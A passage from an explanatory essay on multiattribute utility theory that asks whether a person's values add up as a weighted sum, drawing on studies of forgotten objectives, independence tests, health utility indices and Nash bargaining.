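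|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Average number ticked and produced unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Average number ticked but not produced unaided | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each study, participants had missed slightly more than half of the objectives they ticked, including some that were important to them. In the first study, 10% of participants had missed the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. They ranked their objectives straight after the matching, which might have influenced the rankings. In the second study, participants ranked their objectives about a week after the matching, and the figures were 35% and 79%. In the internship study, students rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had produced themselves averaged 7.4, and those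 they had missed averaged 6.8.

The researchers also describe a real case from the 1990s, in which Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the objectives of Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. He spent about an hour with each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and invited them to revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that it represented the company's objectives. The average executive had named about 14 of them (36%), and only one had named more than half.

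In the internship study, the researchers partly checked whether students would tick almost anything suggested to them. They added a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the items that students rated. It was not on the master list, and no student had mentioned it. Its average rating was 2.9, compared with 4.7 for an objective that only a few students had ticked. So the students distinguished objectives they had forgotten from ones that merely sounded respectable. If anything, the matching made their lists look more complete than they were. For example, one student matched "an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

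We still can't tell from these results how many subvalues people miss. Bond and colleagues did not separate fundamental objectives from means objectives, because the same objective can be fundamental for one person and a means for another. The internship list included enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and possibly getting a full-time offer from the same firm. A student who forgot all three may have forgotten only one thing she wanted for its own sake, or none if she had already listed a good career.

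The studies also did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions. To examine this, Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, removed some objectives from models of real applications, including energy planning and disaster management. They then compared the rankings and measured how much value the smaller models lost. The damage varied widely, depending on how the objectives correlated, how close the competing options were, and how unequal the weights were. For instance, if Ruth forgot an objective on which her job offers barely differed, she would probably make the same choice.

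Ruth's three subvalues, then, probably don't cover everything she cares about in a job. So when her choices don't fit her list, a missing value is a plausible explanation. But this does not show that any particular interaction, such as a liking for balance, is one of the values she forgot.

### Starving with a thousand units of water

A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* described a case in which a weighted sum would be fatal. A person has two subvalues, food and water, each scored by its amount up to 1,000 units. The number of days she survives is

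0.001 × food + 0.001 × water + the smaller of the two

She can have 100 units of each resource and live for just over 100 days, or have 1,000 units of the one she weights more heavily, with none of the other, and live for one day.

Every weighted sum gives a higher score to an option that keeps her alive for only one day. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, 1,000 units of the more heavily weighted resource score at least 500(w₁ + w₂), while 100 units of each resource score 100(w₁ + w₂). Tossing a coin to decide which resource to take gives an expected 500 units of each, so it beats the sensible choice of 100 units of each on both subvalues, but she dies after a day however the coin lands.

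The hidden-value argument implies that the formula for survival must contain something besides food and water. One reply was that it obviously does, because the person wants to stay alive, so survival belongs on the list and food and water should come off it. This is Keeney's second explanation, and it is convincing here because few people dying of thirst want water for its own sake.

The objector agreed about survival but thought the problem would recur with things that are less obviously means to an end. Someone might want both herself and everyone else to be happy, and value either much less without the other. The defender of the weighted sum tried to find new subvalues for that case. If x is her own happiness and y is everyone else's, the new subvalues are the smaller of x and 10y, and the smaller of y and 10x. Three options have (x, y) values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2). The first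 two score 0 on both new subvalues and the third scores 2 on both, so only the third is Pareto-optimal.

The objector then added a coin flip between the first two options. Its expected score is 5 on both x and y, so it is a Pareto improvement on (2, 2). On the new subvalues, it scores 0 and 0, so (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement on it. The Pareto test therefore ranks the two options in opposite orders, depending on whether the person uses x and y or the new subvalues. The defender had chosen the new subvalues to match a preference the objector had already stated, so the match is no evidence that they are her real values.

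Another reply was that food needed a curved scale because the person might be averse to risk. But if she has no water, the number of days she survives is exactly proportional to her food, so a curved food score would misrepresent that case. The commenter who suggested rescaling conceded this, then partly took it back. The commenter decided that expected scores are a sensible basis for the Pareto test as long as the values are independent of one another, and that food and water are not independent, because both are subgoals of survival.

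### What a tie leaves out

Another reply was that Nisan's theorem doesn't apply to the food-and-water case, because the case violates the assumption about options with equal expected scores on all the other subvalues. If the person has 3 units of water and no food, she would presumably take 3 units of food over a 50% chance of 7 units, even though the gamble offers more food on average. The objector answered that she would take the gamble if survival depended on the product of food and water. But her preferences would also violate the assumption once the amount of water could vary, because she would then care whether the food and water came together.

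The objector accepted this and said the important question was now whether the things people intuitively regard as separate values, such as their own happiness and total happiness, satisfy the assumption. The answer was, "Admittedly, I'm pretty sure they don't."

That answer damages the hidden-value argument. According to the argument, Ruth prefers one lottery to another when her subvalues give her no reason to. But the argument compares the lotteries only by their average score on each subvalue, and whether she gets the two gloves together makes no difference to her average score on either glove. Anyone who cares about having both will therefore fail the test, and this is a fault only if we assume that people shouldn't care about combinations. A later section considers whether they may.

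The argument is more persuasive when it is about people. If every member of a society is indifferent between two lotteries after considering everything, and the government prefers one of them, it is fair to ask whose preference the government is serving. But Ruth's income score covers only her income. When two lotteries tie on her income score and her family-time score, we know only that they match on each score separately. She has not yet judged whether it matters that a high salary comes with plenty of time at home.

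### Putting the answer on the list

Even without that problem, the argument proves less than it seems to, because any utility function becomes a weighted sum of subvalues if we add the function itself to the list of subvalues. Ruth can turn her lowest-score rule into a weighted sum by adding "the lowest of my scores" as a fourth subvalue with a weight of 1 and giving the other three a weight of 0. She could do the same with a rule that ranked jobs by how early the employer's name came in the alphabet.

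This move does not work for rules that violate expected utility, such as ranking lotteries by their lowest expected score, but Harsanyi had already excluded those rules by assuming expected utility. A weighted sum can represent any ranking that obeys expected utility, unless there is a limit on what may go on the list.

The charge that a rule adds a value depends on the same limit on what counts as a subvalue. If anything can be a subvalue, Ruth can reply that she had the extra value all along and forgot to mention it. The results from Bond and colleagues make this reply believable. An analyst who rejects it needs a reason to think the extra item is not one of her values, and the algebra doesn't provide one.

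We also cannot tell from the algebra whether an extra term reflects a concern or a mistake. Suppose Ruth forgets to count family time whenever a job pays more than £70,000. Her overall scores will then equal a weighted sum plus a term that cancels out the family-time score for those jobs. Taken literally, that term implies that she places no value on time with her family once her salary is high enough, and she would disagree. The commenter's word "bug" is right for her, but we can tell only because we know she forgot.

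The argument needs a test of what counts as a subvalue that doesn't rely on the choices the subvalue is supposed to explain. *Value-Focused Thinking* offers a useful starting point, which is to ask why an objective is important. Suppose an analyst asks Ruth why she ranks jobs by their lowest score. If she says neglecting any part of her life makes her miserable, balance is a means to her own happiness, which is missing from the list. If she says a balanced life is worth having for its own sake, and still says so after the analyst shows her what she would give up for it, balance has a claim to be a subvalue. If she says she used the lowest score only because it made the jobs easy to compare, she doesn't value balance for itself, and the rule is at fault.

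A proposed value must be able to fail the test. The bogus objective in the internship study is a small example, because the students could have called it important and mostly didn't. An analyst could offer Ruth several possible explanations of her ranking, including one or two that nothing in her choices suggests, and see which she accepts. She would not have to list all her values from memory, which the same study suggests she could not do. She would still have to recognise her own reasons, and Wei Dai's doubt about introspection applies to that too.

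## How can one tell whether a person's values add up or interact?

Asking Ruth to explain her ranking relies on her insight into her own reasons. Decision analysts use a less demanding method, offering a person pairs of options that she will judge differently depending on whether her values add up or interact. The analyst first has to settle the scale of each subvalue, because the same ranking can be represented as a sum on one scale and a product on another.

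### A product that is also a sum

Suppose Ruth ignores usefulness and ranks her original three offers by multiplying the income score by the family-time score.

| Job | Income | Family time | Sum | Product | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 90 | 20 | 110 | 1,800 | 7.50 |
| Hospital | 40 | 60 | 100 | 2,400 | 7.78 |
| Council | 30 | 50 | 80 | 1,500 | 7.31 |

The plain sum puts the bank first and the product puts the hospital first, but this difference doesn't establish that Ruth's two values interact. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Adding the logarithms of the scores therefore gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores, for these jobs and for any others with positive scores. If Ruth only ever ranks jobs whose outcomes are certain, we can't tell from her choices whether she is multiplying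 scores or adding their logarithms. The claim that her values combine linearly has meaning only once the scales are fixed.

Choices between lotteries are one way to fix a person's utility function. Suppose Ruth can take a job that scores 50 on both subvalues or a gamble with an even chance of 90 on both or 10 on both. If her utility is the product of the two scores, the gamble has an expected utility of 4,100 and the certain job has 2,500, so she gambles. If her utility is the sum of their logarithms, the gamble has 6.80 and the certain job has 7.82, so she takes the job. The two formulas lead to different choices here even though they rank all certain outcomes the same way. Once Ruth's choices have fixed her utility function, the analyst can still choose its zero and unit but can no longer replace the product with the sum of logarithms.

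Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, points out that a person's values may add up when outcomes are certain but not when she chooses between lotteries, for instance if her utility is the logarithm of a sum. He expected weighted sums to suit most decisions without risk, but thought many risky decisions would need a different rule.

### Asking how big an improvement is

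An analyst can also fix the scale by asking how much better one thing is than another. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, illustrate this with a doctor choosing where to work. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. These numbers rank the cities and also show that moving from Boston to San Francisco would be a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Taking logarithms or squares would keep the ranking but could change which improvement is bigger.

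Scores of this kind add up only if an improvement on one subvalue is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer call this condition difference independence and take it from a 1979 paper by Dyer and Sarin. The analyst could ask Ruth whether going from 14 to 20 hours a week with her family would be as big an improvement in a job paying £75,000 as in one paying £45,000.

Analysts who skip this question can get the ranking wrong. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, which runs from 0.2 to 1, by the square root of its length in years and a term for consumption. Asked which level of quality is halfway in value, this person naturally says 0.6. On the logarithmic scale, which makes the three terms add up, the halfway point is about 0.45. To find it, the analyst has to ask for the level at which the person would give up as many years to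 rise from 0.2 to that level as to rise from that level to 1. With 50 years to live, this person would give up 40 for either improvement.

If an analyst accepts the answer of 0.6, gets a similar answer for length of life, and adds the resulting scores, the analyst's rule matches neither the product nor the sum of logarithms. For example, the choice might be between 25 years at quality 0.6 and 4 years at quality 1, with the same consumption in both. The person's own formula favours the longer life by 3 to 2, but if both scores run from 0 to 1 and have equal weights, the analyst's sum favours the shorter life by 0.64 to 0.60.

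According to Smith and Dyer, almost nobody asks the harder question in practice. Their paper arose from a disagreement over a US Air Force study that scored 43 proposed air and space systems on 134 attributes and added the scores. The project teams had agreed on the shape of each attribute's curve without trading that attribute off against the others, which makes sense only if difference independence holds.

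Some economists distrust questions about the size of an improvement, because the answers don't correspond to any choice. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who wrote that he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant. Smith suggested using money instead. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, living in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year to her. Dyer replied that adding up such prices still assumes difference independence, because the $20,000 must not depend on her salary, and she might well pay more to live in San Francisco if she earned more.

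The two methods can produce different scales. Ruth's £50,000 scored 50 by her choices between gambles and 40 by her own judgement. Her values might therefore add up on one scale and not on the other. The argument for the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries, so a test of it has to use lotteries too.

### Three tests

Analysts distinguish three conditions, each with its own question.

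| Condition | A question for Ruth | What the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | You would give up £1,500 a year for another hour at home if the work rated 30 for usefulness. Would you give up the same if it rated 80? | With three or more subvalues, a sum that ranks certain outcomes correctly |
| Utility independence | With 14 hours a week at home, you are indifferent between £50,000 for certain and an even chance of £30,000 or £80,000. Would you still be with 22 hours? | With two subvalues, a weighted sum plus at most one interaction term |
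| Additive independence | Would you rather have an even chance of the best or the worst on both, or an even chance of the best on one and the worst on the other? | If she is always indifferent, a weighted sum of utilities |

*Preferential independence* applies to outcomes that are certain. A group of subvalues has it if Ruth's preferences among levels of those subvalues stay the same no matter where everything else is fixed. The sum in the table requires every group to satisfy this condition. With only two subvalues, the condition requires little more than that a higher salary is always better, so theorists replace it with a stronger condition on how trade-offs match up.

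*Utility independence*, which Keeney introduced in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971), is the same condition applied to preferences among lotteries. Keeney explains in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (1976) that it is the stronger condition, because a certain outcome is a lottery with one possible result. Suppose Ruth's utility is the logarithm of her income score plus her family-time score. She always prefers more income, whatever her family time. But with a family-time score of 10, she would prefer a guaranteed income score of 30 to an even chance of 0 or 100, and with a family-time score of 100, she would prefer the gamble. Her caution about money depends on how much family time she has, so her income is not utility independent of her family time.

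An analyst might need to test six groups of Ruth's subvalues, the three single ones and the three pairs. Keeney proved that if two overlapping groups are each utility independent of everything outside them, then so are their union, their overlap and the parts they don't share. So an analyst who confirms the condition for income with family time, and for family time with usefulness, doesn't need to test the other four groups.

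The both-or-neither lotteries with the gloves tested a condition called *additive independence*. To meet it, Ruth must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities for each subvalue taken separately, and the question in the table covers only one such pair. Fischer, who called the condition marginality, credited Peter Fishburn with proving that a weighted sum requires it. He thought it very strong, and illustrated this with two gambles. The first offers an even chance of $5,000 and a new Volvo, or $10 and a rusty hubcap. The second offers an even chance of $5,000 and the hubcap, or $10 and the Volvo. Both give the same chance of the money and of the car. In what he called a casual survey, most people preferred the second because they were sure to get something valuable.

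That preference could come from caution about the total rather than from money and cars being worth less together. A person could think the Volvo exactly as big an improvement with $5,000 as without it, and still dislike the risk of ending up with nothing. Her utility would then be a curved function of a sum. Additive independence would fail because of her caution, and an analyst who tested only lotteries could mistake this for an interaction between the two goods. Also testing difference independence would help to distinguish caution from interaction.

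Real people can answer questions like these. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) describes interviewing the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. She had to balance the risk of running short against the risk of blood going out of date. Although she had no scientific training, Keeney confirmed utility independence for both concerns and built a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

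### Adding one interaction term

If Ruth's two subvalues, income and family time, are utility independent of each other, her overall utility can take only one form. Let u₁ and u₂ be her utilities for income and family time, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and let u be her overall utility on the same scale. Let k₁ be u when income is at its best and family time at its worst, and let k₂ be u in the opposite case.

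1. When income is at its worst, overall utility rises from 0 to k₂ as family time goes from worst to best. In between it equals k₂u₂.

2. When income is at its best, overall utility rises from k₁ to 1. Her attitude to gambles on family time is the same as before, so in between it equals k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂.

3. Now fix family time at any level and let income vary. Because her attitude to gambles on income doesn't depend on family time, overall utility moves from the figure in step 1 to the figure in step 2 in proportion to u₁. Working this out gives

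u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Keeney writes the last coefficient as k·k₁·k₂, where k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). If k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, the last term is zero and the result is a weighted sum. Otherwise the two subvalues interact. The table compares three cases, and its last two columns show the utilities of two gambles.

| k₁ and k₂ | Coefficient of u₁u₂ | k | Best on one only | Best on both | Even chance of both or neither | Even chance of one or the other |
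|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 each | +0.4 | 4.44 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 each | −0.4 | −0.82 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If both constants are 0.3, income and family time complement each other. Going from the worst salary to the best adds 0.3 if Ruth has hardly any time at home, and 0.7 if she has plenty. Her preferences would look like this if an hour with her family were worth more when she had money to spend on it. She would prefer the gamble on both or neither. The gloves are the limiting case, in which k₁ and k₂ are 0 and the coefficient of u₁u₂ is 1.

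With constants of 0.7, salary and time at home are substitutes. The best salary adds 0.7 if she has little time at home but only 0.3 if she has plenty. She would rather be sure of doing well on one of them. The people who preferred Fischer's second gamble answered this way.

A person with more than two subvalues can still use a single k if the right independence conditions hold. But Feeny, Krahn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Valuing Health Outcomes* that every pair of subvalues must then interact in the same direction. Ruth could not treat income and family time as complements and income and usefulness as substitutes. The more general multilinear form allows this but requires her to answer many more questions. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem that used it with 20 US Air Force pilots, who judged how safe it was to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining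 fuel. Even with only three attributes, the form required three utility functions and eight further constants for each pilot. Yntema and Klem then checked each pilot's function against his choices between 40 pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory.

### Ten students and 27 jobs

Fischer ran an experiment on a decision much like Ruth's. Ten engineering and business students at the University of Michigan, close to graduating, judged 27 hypothetical job offers. The offers combined three salaries ($9,000, $11,000 and $14,000), three cities (Boston, Cleveland and Tulsa) and three types of work, which each student had described beforehand as very good, good and fair.

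The students rated each offer from 0 to 100 as if it were certain. They also judged each offer against a gamble, imagining that it would expire before they heard from the best employer on the list. If they let it go and the best job fell through, they would be left with the worst. They then said what chance of getting the best job would make them indifferent between accepting the offer and waiting.

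The second set of answers barely departed from a weighted sum, though Fischer had expected a clear departure. The separate effects of salary, city and type of work accounted for 99.2% of the variation across jobs in the ratings and 98.8% in the gambles. These percentages come from pooling the students, so one student who treated salary and city as complements could have cancelled out another who treated them as substitutes. But Fischer also built an additive utility function for each student from separate questions. Its typical error in predicting the student's answers about gambles was 9 points out of 100. Students' own answers also differed by 9 points on average when he repeated a question, so an interaction term could have explained little more.

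He warned against relying too heavily on this result because the jobs were hypothetical, there were only ten students, and other kinds of decisions might turn out differently.

### Eight dimensions of health

Health economists often need a single number for how good or bad a state of health is, so that they can compare treatments. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 describes a person's health by eight dimensions: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, thinking and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible states. No survey could ask about all of them, so the index combines the dimensions with a multiplicative formula.

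The original formula came from a random sample of residents of Hamilton, Ontario. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) reports that the researchers fitted the formula to one survey and checked it against another, in which people judged 73 health states directly. Agreement between the formula and those judgments was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

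Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, repeated the exercise in five Japanese cities. They built the formula from interviews with 774 people and checked it against interviews with 263 others. Agreement was lower, at 0.742 over 53 states.

The Japanese constants show how large the interaction is. Each constant is the loss from being at the worst level on one dimension while the other seven are perfect, on a scale where the worst level on all eight is a loss of 1. The constants range from 0.46 for hearing to 0.63 for thinking, and they sum to 4.50. If losses on different dimensions added up, the constants would sum to 1.

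The formula handles this by having each impairment remove a share of the remaining utility rather than a fixed amount. The worst level of vision alone lowers utility by 0.58, leaving 0.42. The worst level of walking, which would also lower utility by 0.58 alone, then leaves about 42% of that 0.42, or 0.18. Restoring vision therefore adds 0.58 for someone who is otherwise well, but only about 0.24 for someone who also has the worst level of walking. Losses on the two dimensions are substitutes, which makes good vision and good mobility complements.

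These figures are population averages, and a formula that fits averages may not fit any individual. Still, if every respondent's losses had summed to 1, the averages should have summed to about 1 too. The method may explain some of the gap, since the researchers obtained many of the scores from a rating scale and converted them to gamble utilities with a curve, and people may judge a severe impairment harshly when they see it alone. But the distortion would have to be very large to turn 1 into 4.50.

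Feeny and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a wider body of work. They report substantial evidence that preferences about different dimensions of health interact, which they say casts doubt on scoring formulas that only add. Adding is still the most common approach, and the widely used EQ-5D questionnaire usually relies on it.

The Japanese formula is so close to a pure product that it raises the opening puzzle about scale again. Adding the logarithms of its eight factors would rank health states that are certain just as well. The difference matters because health economists also multiply the numbers by years of life and average them over patients whose outcomes are uncertain, and replacing the numbers with their logarithms would change the results of both calculations.

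### Do people value the combination?

The health results have two possible explanations. People may care about combinations, and think that being able to see is worth more to someone who can also walk. Or the list may contain means to some further end, which is Keeney's diagnosis. Fischer took the second view of left and right shoes, and suggested counting pairs instead.

The second reading fits health rather well. Few people value dexterity apart from what they can do with it. Feeny and colleagues also mention that the index leaves out social life, which problems with vision, hearing, speech, emotion and thinking often restrict. Someone whose speech is badly impaired may already have lost much of her social life, so losing her hearing too would take less from her than from someone who talks to friends every day. That would produce the kind of interaction the surveys found, even if people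 valued each item on a corrected list, including social life, independently of the others.

Caution about the total could explain the Volvo gambles but not the health results. A cautious person would rather be sure of one impairment than take an even chance of having both or neither. The Japanese formula implies the opposite. It assigns a utility of about 0.59 to an even chance of perfect health or the worst level of both vision and walking, and 0.42 to having just one of those impairments for certain.

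There is much less evidence that redefining the list works. Smith and Dyer mention it in one sentence as something an analyst might try, and Fischer's pairs of shoes are only an example. Neither reports how often it has restored additivity with real people. A fair test would be to write the new list, ask people whether they want each item for its own sake, and then offer them new both-or-neither gambles on those items. Indifference would mean that the old interaction came from the list. If interactions kept appearing on lists people accepted, that would be strong evidence that they value combinations.

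### How much a weighted sum gets wrong

A weighted sum may be close enough even when values interact, but the usual measure of fit, the share of variation the sum accounts for, makes it look closer than it is. In the earlier case where k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, the four extreme combinations of income and family time have utilities of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1. The best-fitting sum accounts for 93% of the variation among them, although the value of a better salary more than doubles when family time goes from worst to best. For the gloves, where one is useless without the other, a sum still accounts for two-thirds of the variation. No sum can reproduce the preference between gambles that reveals the interaction.

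The fit also depends on how widely the options vary. Suppose Ruth has the same utility function, but all her offers have utilities between 0.4 and 0.6 on both subvalues. Moving from the lowest salary to the highest now adds 0.092 when family time is at the bottom of that range and 0.108 when it is at the top, and a sum accounts for 99.7% of the variation among the four corners. This may partly explain why the values of Fischer's students looked so additive and those in the health surveys did not. Even the worst job in his experiment was one a graduate might reasonably take, whereas the health index includes states that some people consider worse than death. His 98.8% is good evidence that a weighted sum works for choosing among ordinary jobs, but weak evidence that the students' values didn't interact at all.

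Fischer used 1,000 randomly generated options to test psychologists' earlier claim that a sum approximates almost any rule well, provided that more of each attribute is always better. When the true rule included products of two attributes at a time, the best additive approximation correlated with it at 0.96 or higher. When it included the product of all the attributes together, the correlation was 0.68 with six attributes and 0.48 with nine. By comparison, using equal weights with nine attributes, when the most important should have counted 81 times as much as the least, still gave a correlation of 0.77. Using the wrong rule can therefore be worse than using the right rule with badly wrong weights.

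Fischer's options were random, so a high score on one attribute did not tend to go with a low score on another. On real shortlists it does, at least when no option is a Pareto improvement on another. Suppose Ruth is choosing among three jobs whose utilities for income and family time are (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). In an additive model with equal weights, they tie. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, the balanced job scores 0.40 and the other two score 0.34, so the balanced job comes first only because of the interaction. Richards had this kind of case in mind when he warned that an additive model can rank the option a commander prefers overall below options that do well only on individual objectives.

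Fischer advised using a weighted sum for risky decisions only after checking that the person is indifferent between gambles that differ only in which levels occur together. If she isn't, or if the analyst can't ask, he recommended first working out how she ranks outcomes that involve no risk, then using a few gambles to find the curve that turns that ranking into utilities.

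## Must the weights stay the same from one choice to the next?

Even if Ruth's values don't interact, the rate at which she trades one for another might change with her options. Armstrong's theorem allows this, because its weights apply only to a single set of options. Wei Dai made this his main objection in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*. He treated a decision procedure as a function that takes any set of options and returns one of them. Such a procedure could always return a Pareto-optimal option without maximizing any single weighted sum, because each set might need different weights. Another commenter traced the problem to the order of the quantifiers. The theorem shows that every situation has some weights that fit it, but a person with a utility function has one set of weights that fits every situation.

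### Two employers

Wei Dai was thinking of bargaining rules. John Nash proposed the best known one in 1950, for two people who can both gain from an agreement. It selects the option with the largest product of their gains, measured from the *disagreement point*, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree.

We can treat Ruth's income and her family time as the two parties. Suppose she expects a call from one of two employers. Either will let her divide a package between extra income (x points) and extra family time (y points). If she refuses, she keeps a job that pays £30,000 and leaves her 10 hours a week at home, which scores 0 on both. With the second employer, she gives up two points of income for each point of family time.

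| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Best packages available | x + y = 10 | x + 2y = 10 |
| Package with the largest product | (5, 5) | (5, 2.5) |
| Implied weights, income to family time | 1 : 1 | 1 : 2 |

The weights come from the slope of the frontier at the chosen package, and they also follow from the product itself. At (5, 2.5), a tiny addition to family time raises the product by five times the amount added, while a tiny addition to income raises it by two and a half times. So the rule gives more weight to whichever subvalue has gained less.

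No fixed weights can reproduce both choices. With equal weights, Ruth would take (10, 0) from the second employer, because it scores 10 and the package she chose scores 7.5. With weights of 1 to 2, she would take (0, 10) from the first, because it scores 20 and the package she chose scores 15. A defender of the weighted sum suggested finding the range of weights that fits each choice and picking a ratio from the overlap. That works when the ranges are wide, as they often are with only a few options, but here each choice fits only one ratio, and the two ratios differ.

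Taking logarithms would again turn the product into a sum, with equal weights for both employers, but again only when the outcomes are certain. Nash's rule multiplies *expected* gains, so it rates a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as highly as a certain (5, 5). The expected sum of logarithms would rank the coin flip below any package in which both gains are positive.

### Deciding before the call

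Nisan accepted Wei Dai's point about separate choices, but replied that a person with a prior over the sets of options she might face can choose one procedure for all of them. That procedure has an expected score on each subvalue, so we can ask whether it is Pareto-optimal by those scores.

Ruth could do better on average with a different plan. If the two calls are equally likely, her packages of (5, 5) and (5, 2.5) average (5, 3.75). Taking (0, 10) from the first employer and (10, 0) from the second would average (5, 5). That gives her the same average income and more family time, because she takes all her family time from the employer where she gives up less income for it. If she took (1, 9) from the first employer and still took (10, 0) from the second, she would average (5.5, 4.5), which is more of both than her original packages give her.

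A fixed weighted sum can produce this plan. If a point of family time is worth 1.5 points of income, it is worth giving up one point of income for it, but not two. Any value between one and two gives the same plan.

Welfare economists would say that Ruth's original procedure satisfies the Pareto principle *ex post* but not *ex ante*. Mongin and Pivato explain that the *ex post* principle is applied after uncertainty is resolved, and the *ex ante* principle before. Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) proves a related result for societies. It considers rules that choose a distribution of utility from any convex set of possibilities, and requires them to be linear, which means roughly that a society must get the same expected utilities whether it decides before or after the uncertainty is resolved. The only Pareto-optimal rules that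 satisfy this condition are utilitarian ones, which maximise a weighted sum. When Myerson relaxed linearity to concavity and required the rule to ignore irrelevant alternatives, egalitarian rules also satisfied the conditions, but no others did.

Nash's rule fails the linearity condition in Ruth's case, but it need not give her a wasteful plan. If she applies the rule once, to the whole plan, the largest product of average gains in income and family time is 5 × 5, and it comes from the plan that beat her original procedure. Nisan's reply is therefore an argument for deciding in advance, which someone using Nash's rule can also do. In a paper on moral uncertainty discussed below, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the difference between bargaining over each decision and bargaining over all of them the problem of small worlds.

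Bargaining in advance yields one set of weights, but they depend on the prior over which employer will call. If the first employer is 90% likely to call, the bargain averages (5, 5) and implies weights of 1 to 1. If the second is 90% likely to call, it averages (5.5, 2.75) and implies weights of 1 to 2. Wei Dai made this point in reply to Nisan. A commenter then proposed a prior over priors. That would settle Ruth's weights, but they would then depend on the prior over priors.

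Nisan's addendum about past and present beliefs also matters for this reason. Suppose the second employer has now called. Given Ruth's present beliefs, (5, 2.5) is Pareto-optimal. Given her beliefs last week, it is part of a wasteful plan, and the better plan takes (10, 0). Another commenter warned that readers would misunderstand the theorem if they thought its weights expressed only values, because the weights can also depend on a person's beliefs about the world.

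Planning ahead also requires Ruth to keep to the plan. If the first employer calls, she gets no extra income, and the thought of what she would have earned from the second may not console her. She will be tempted to settle for (5, 5) if she bargains afresh with each call, but if she has really adopted a value of 1.5, she now prefers the package (0, 10) and has no reason to go back on the plan.

She must also be willing to let one of her values get nothing in a particular case. This is easier to accept if the calls come every year, because her results over the years will be close to her average scores. If she gets only one call, she will live with a single outcome. If the last few pounds matter less to her than the first, her income scores should already reflect that, so her remaining objection would be that having some of each value matters in itself. Nisan's theorem assumes that she has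 no such preference, but the health surveys suggest that it is common.

### Weights that come after the decision

Wei Dai argued that in bargaining, too, the decision comes before the weights. Two people who want an AI system to make a joint choice for them could work out the bargain, read the weights off the slope of the frontier, and program the system to maximise the weighted sum. The system would then choose the option they had already found. They could instead program it to apply the bargaining rule directly, and he saw no reason to prefer the longer route. The defender of the weighted sum answered that the theorem shows only that people *can* represent the choice as maximising a weighted sum, and Wei Dai more or less agreed.

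In Ruth's case, the longer route doesn't even recover the answer. With the first employer and weights of 1 to 1, every package on the frontier scores 10, so (5, 5) ties with (10, 0). A curved frontier would avoid these ties, but the decision still wouldn't have depended on the sum.

Weights save Ruth effort only if she can reuse them, and she can't if they change with her options. They are also useful if she knows them before she sees the options. At her earlier rate of 0.6 points of income for a point of family time, she would take all her gains as income, whichever employer calls. The objection is therefore strong against someone who hopes to derive weights from the theorem, but much weaker if the weights come from a person's stable trade-offs.

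Sometimes a rough idea of the weights is enough, as in Nisan's example of charity. A small donor's gift hardly changes how much good the next pound does at any charity, so her frontier is close to a straight line. If she maximises a weighted sum, she will almost always give everything to one cause, whereas under Nash's rule she would split the gift. Nisan was fairly confident that small donors should not split their gifts, with some exceptions, though the theorem doesn't determine which cause they should choose. Wei Dai thought this was a reasonable but local improvement, and far from a reason to run one's whole life by a utility function.

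### Bargaining inside one person

The most developed case for bargaining within a person is Garrabrant's series of LessWrong posts on what he calls geometric rationality. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), he begins with the difficulty of putting different people's utilities on a common scale. He assumes that we know how much each person counts and where the zero of each person's utility lies, and that everyone can gain at once. The utilities can then be scaled so that the same option maximises both their sum and the lowest of them, and this is the option Nash's rule selects.

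With Ruth's second employer, the scaling divides income by 5 and family time by 2.5, so the package (5, 2.5) scores 1 on both. No other package has a higher total, and every other one has a lower minimum. With the first employer, income and family time both have to be divided by 5. The scaling therefore changes with the options, just as the implied weights did.

Nash's rule is attractive because nobody has to find a common unit. If we double every family-time score, every product doubles and the choice stays the same. That helps when people's utilities can't be compared, but it is strange in a rule for Ruth, who can say what an hour is worth to her, because the rule doesn't use her answer. A weighted version can make family time count for more by raising its gain to a higher power, but someone still has to choose the power.

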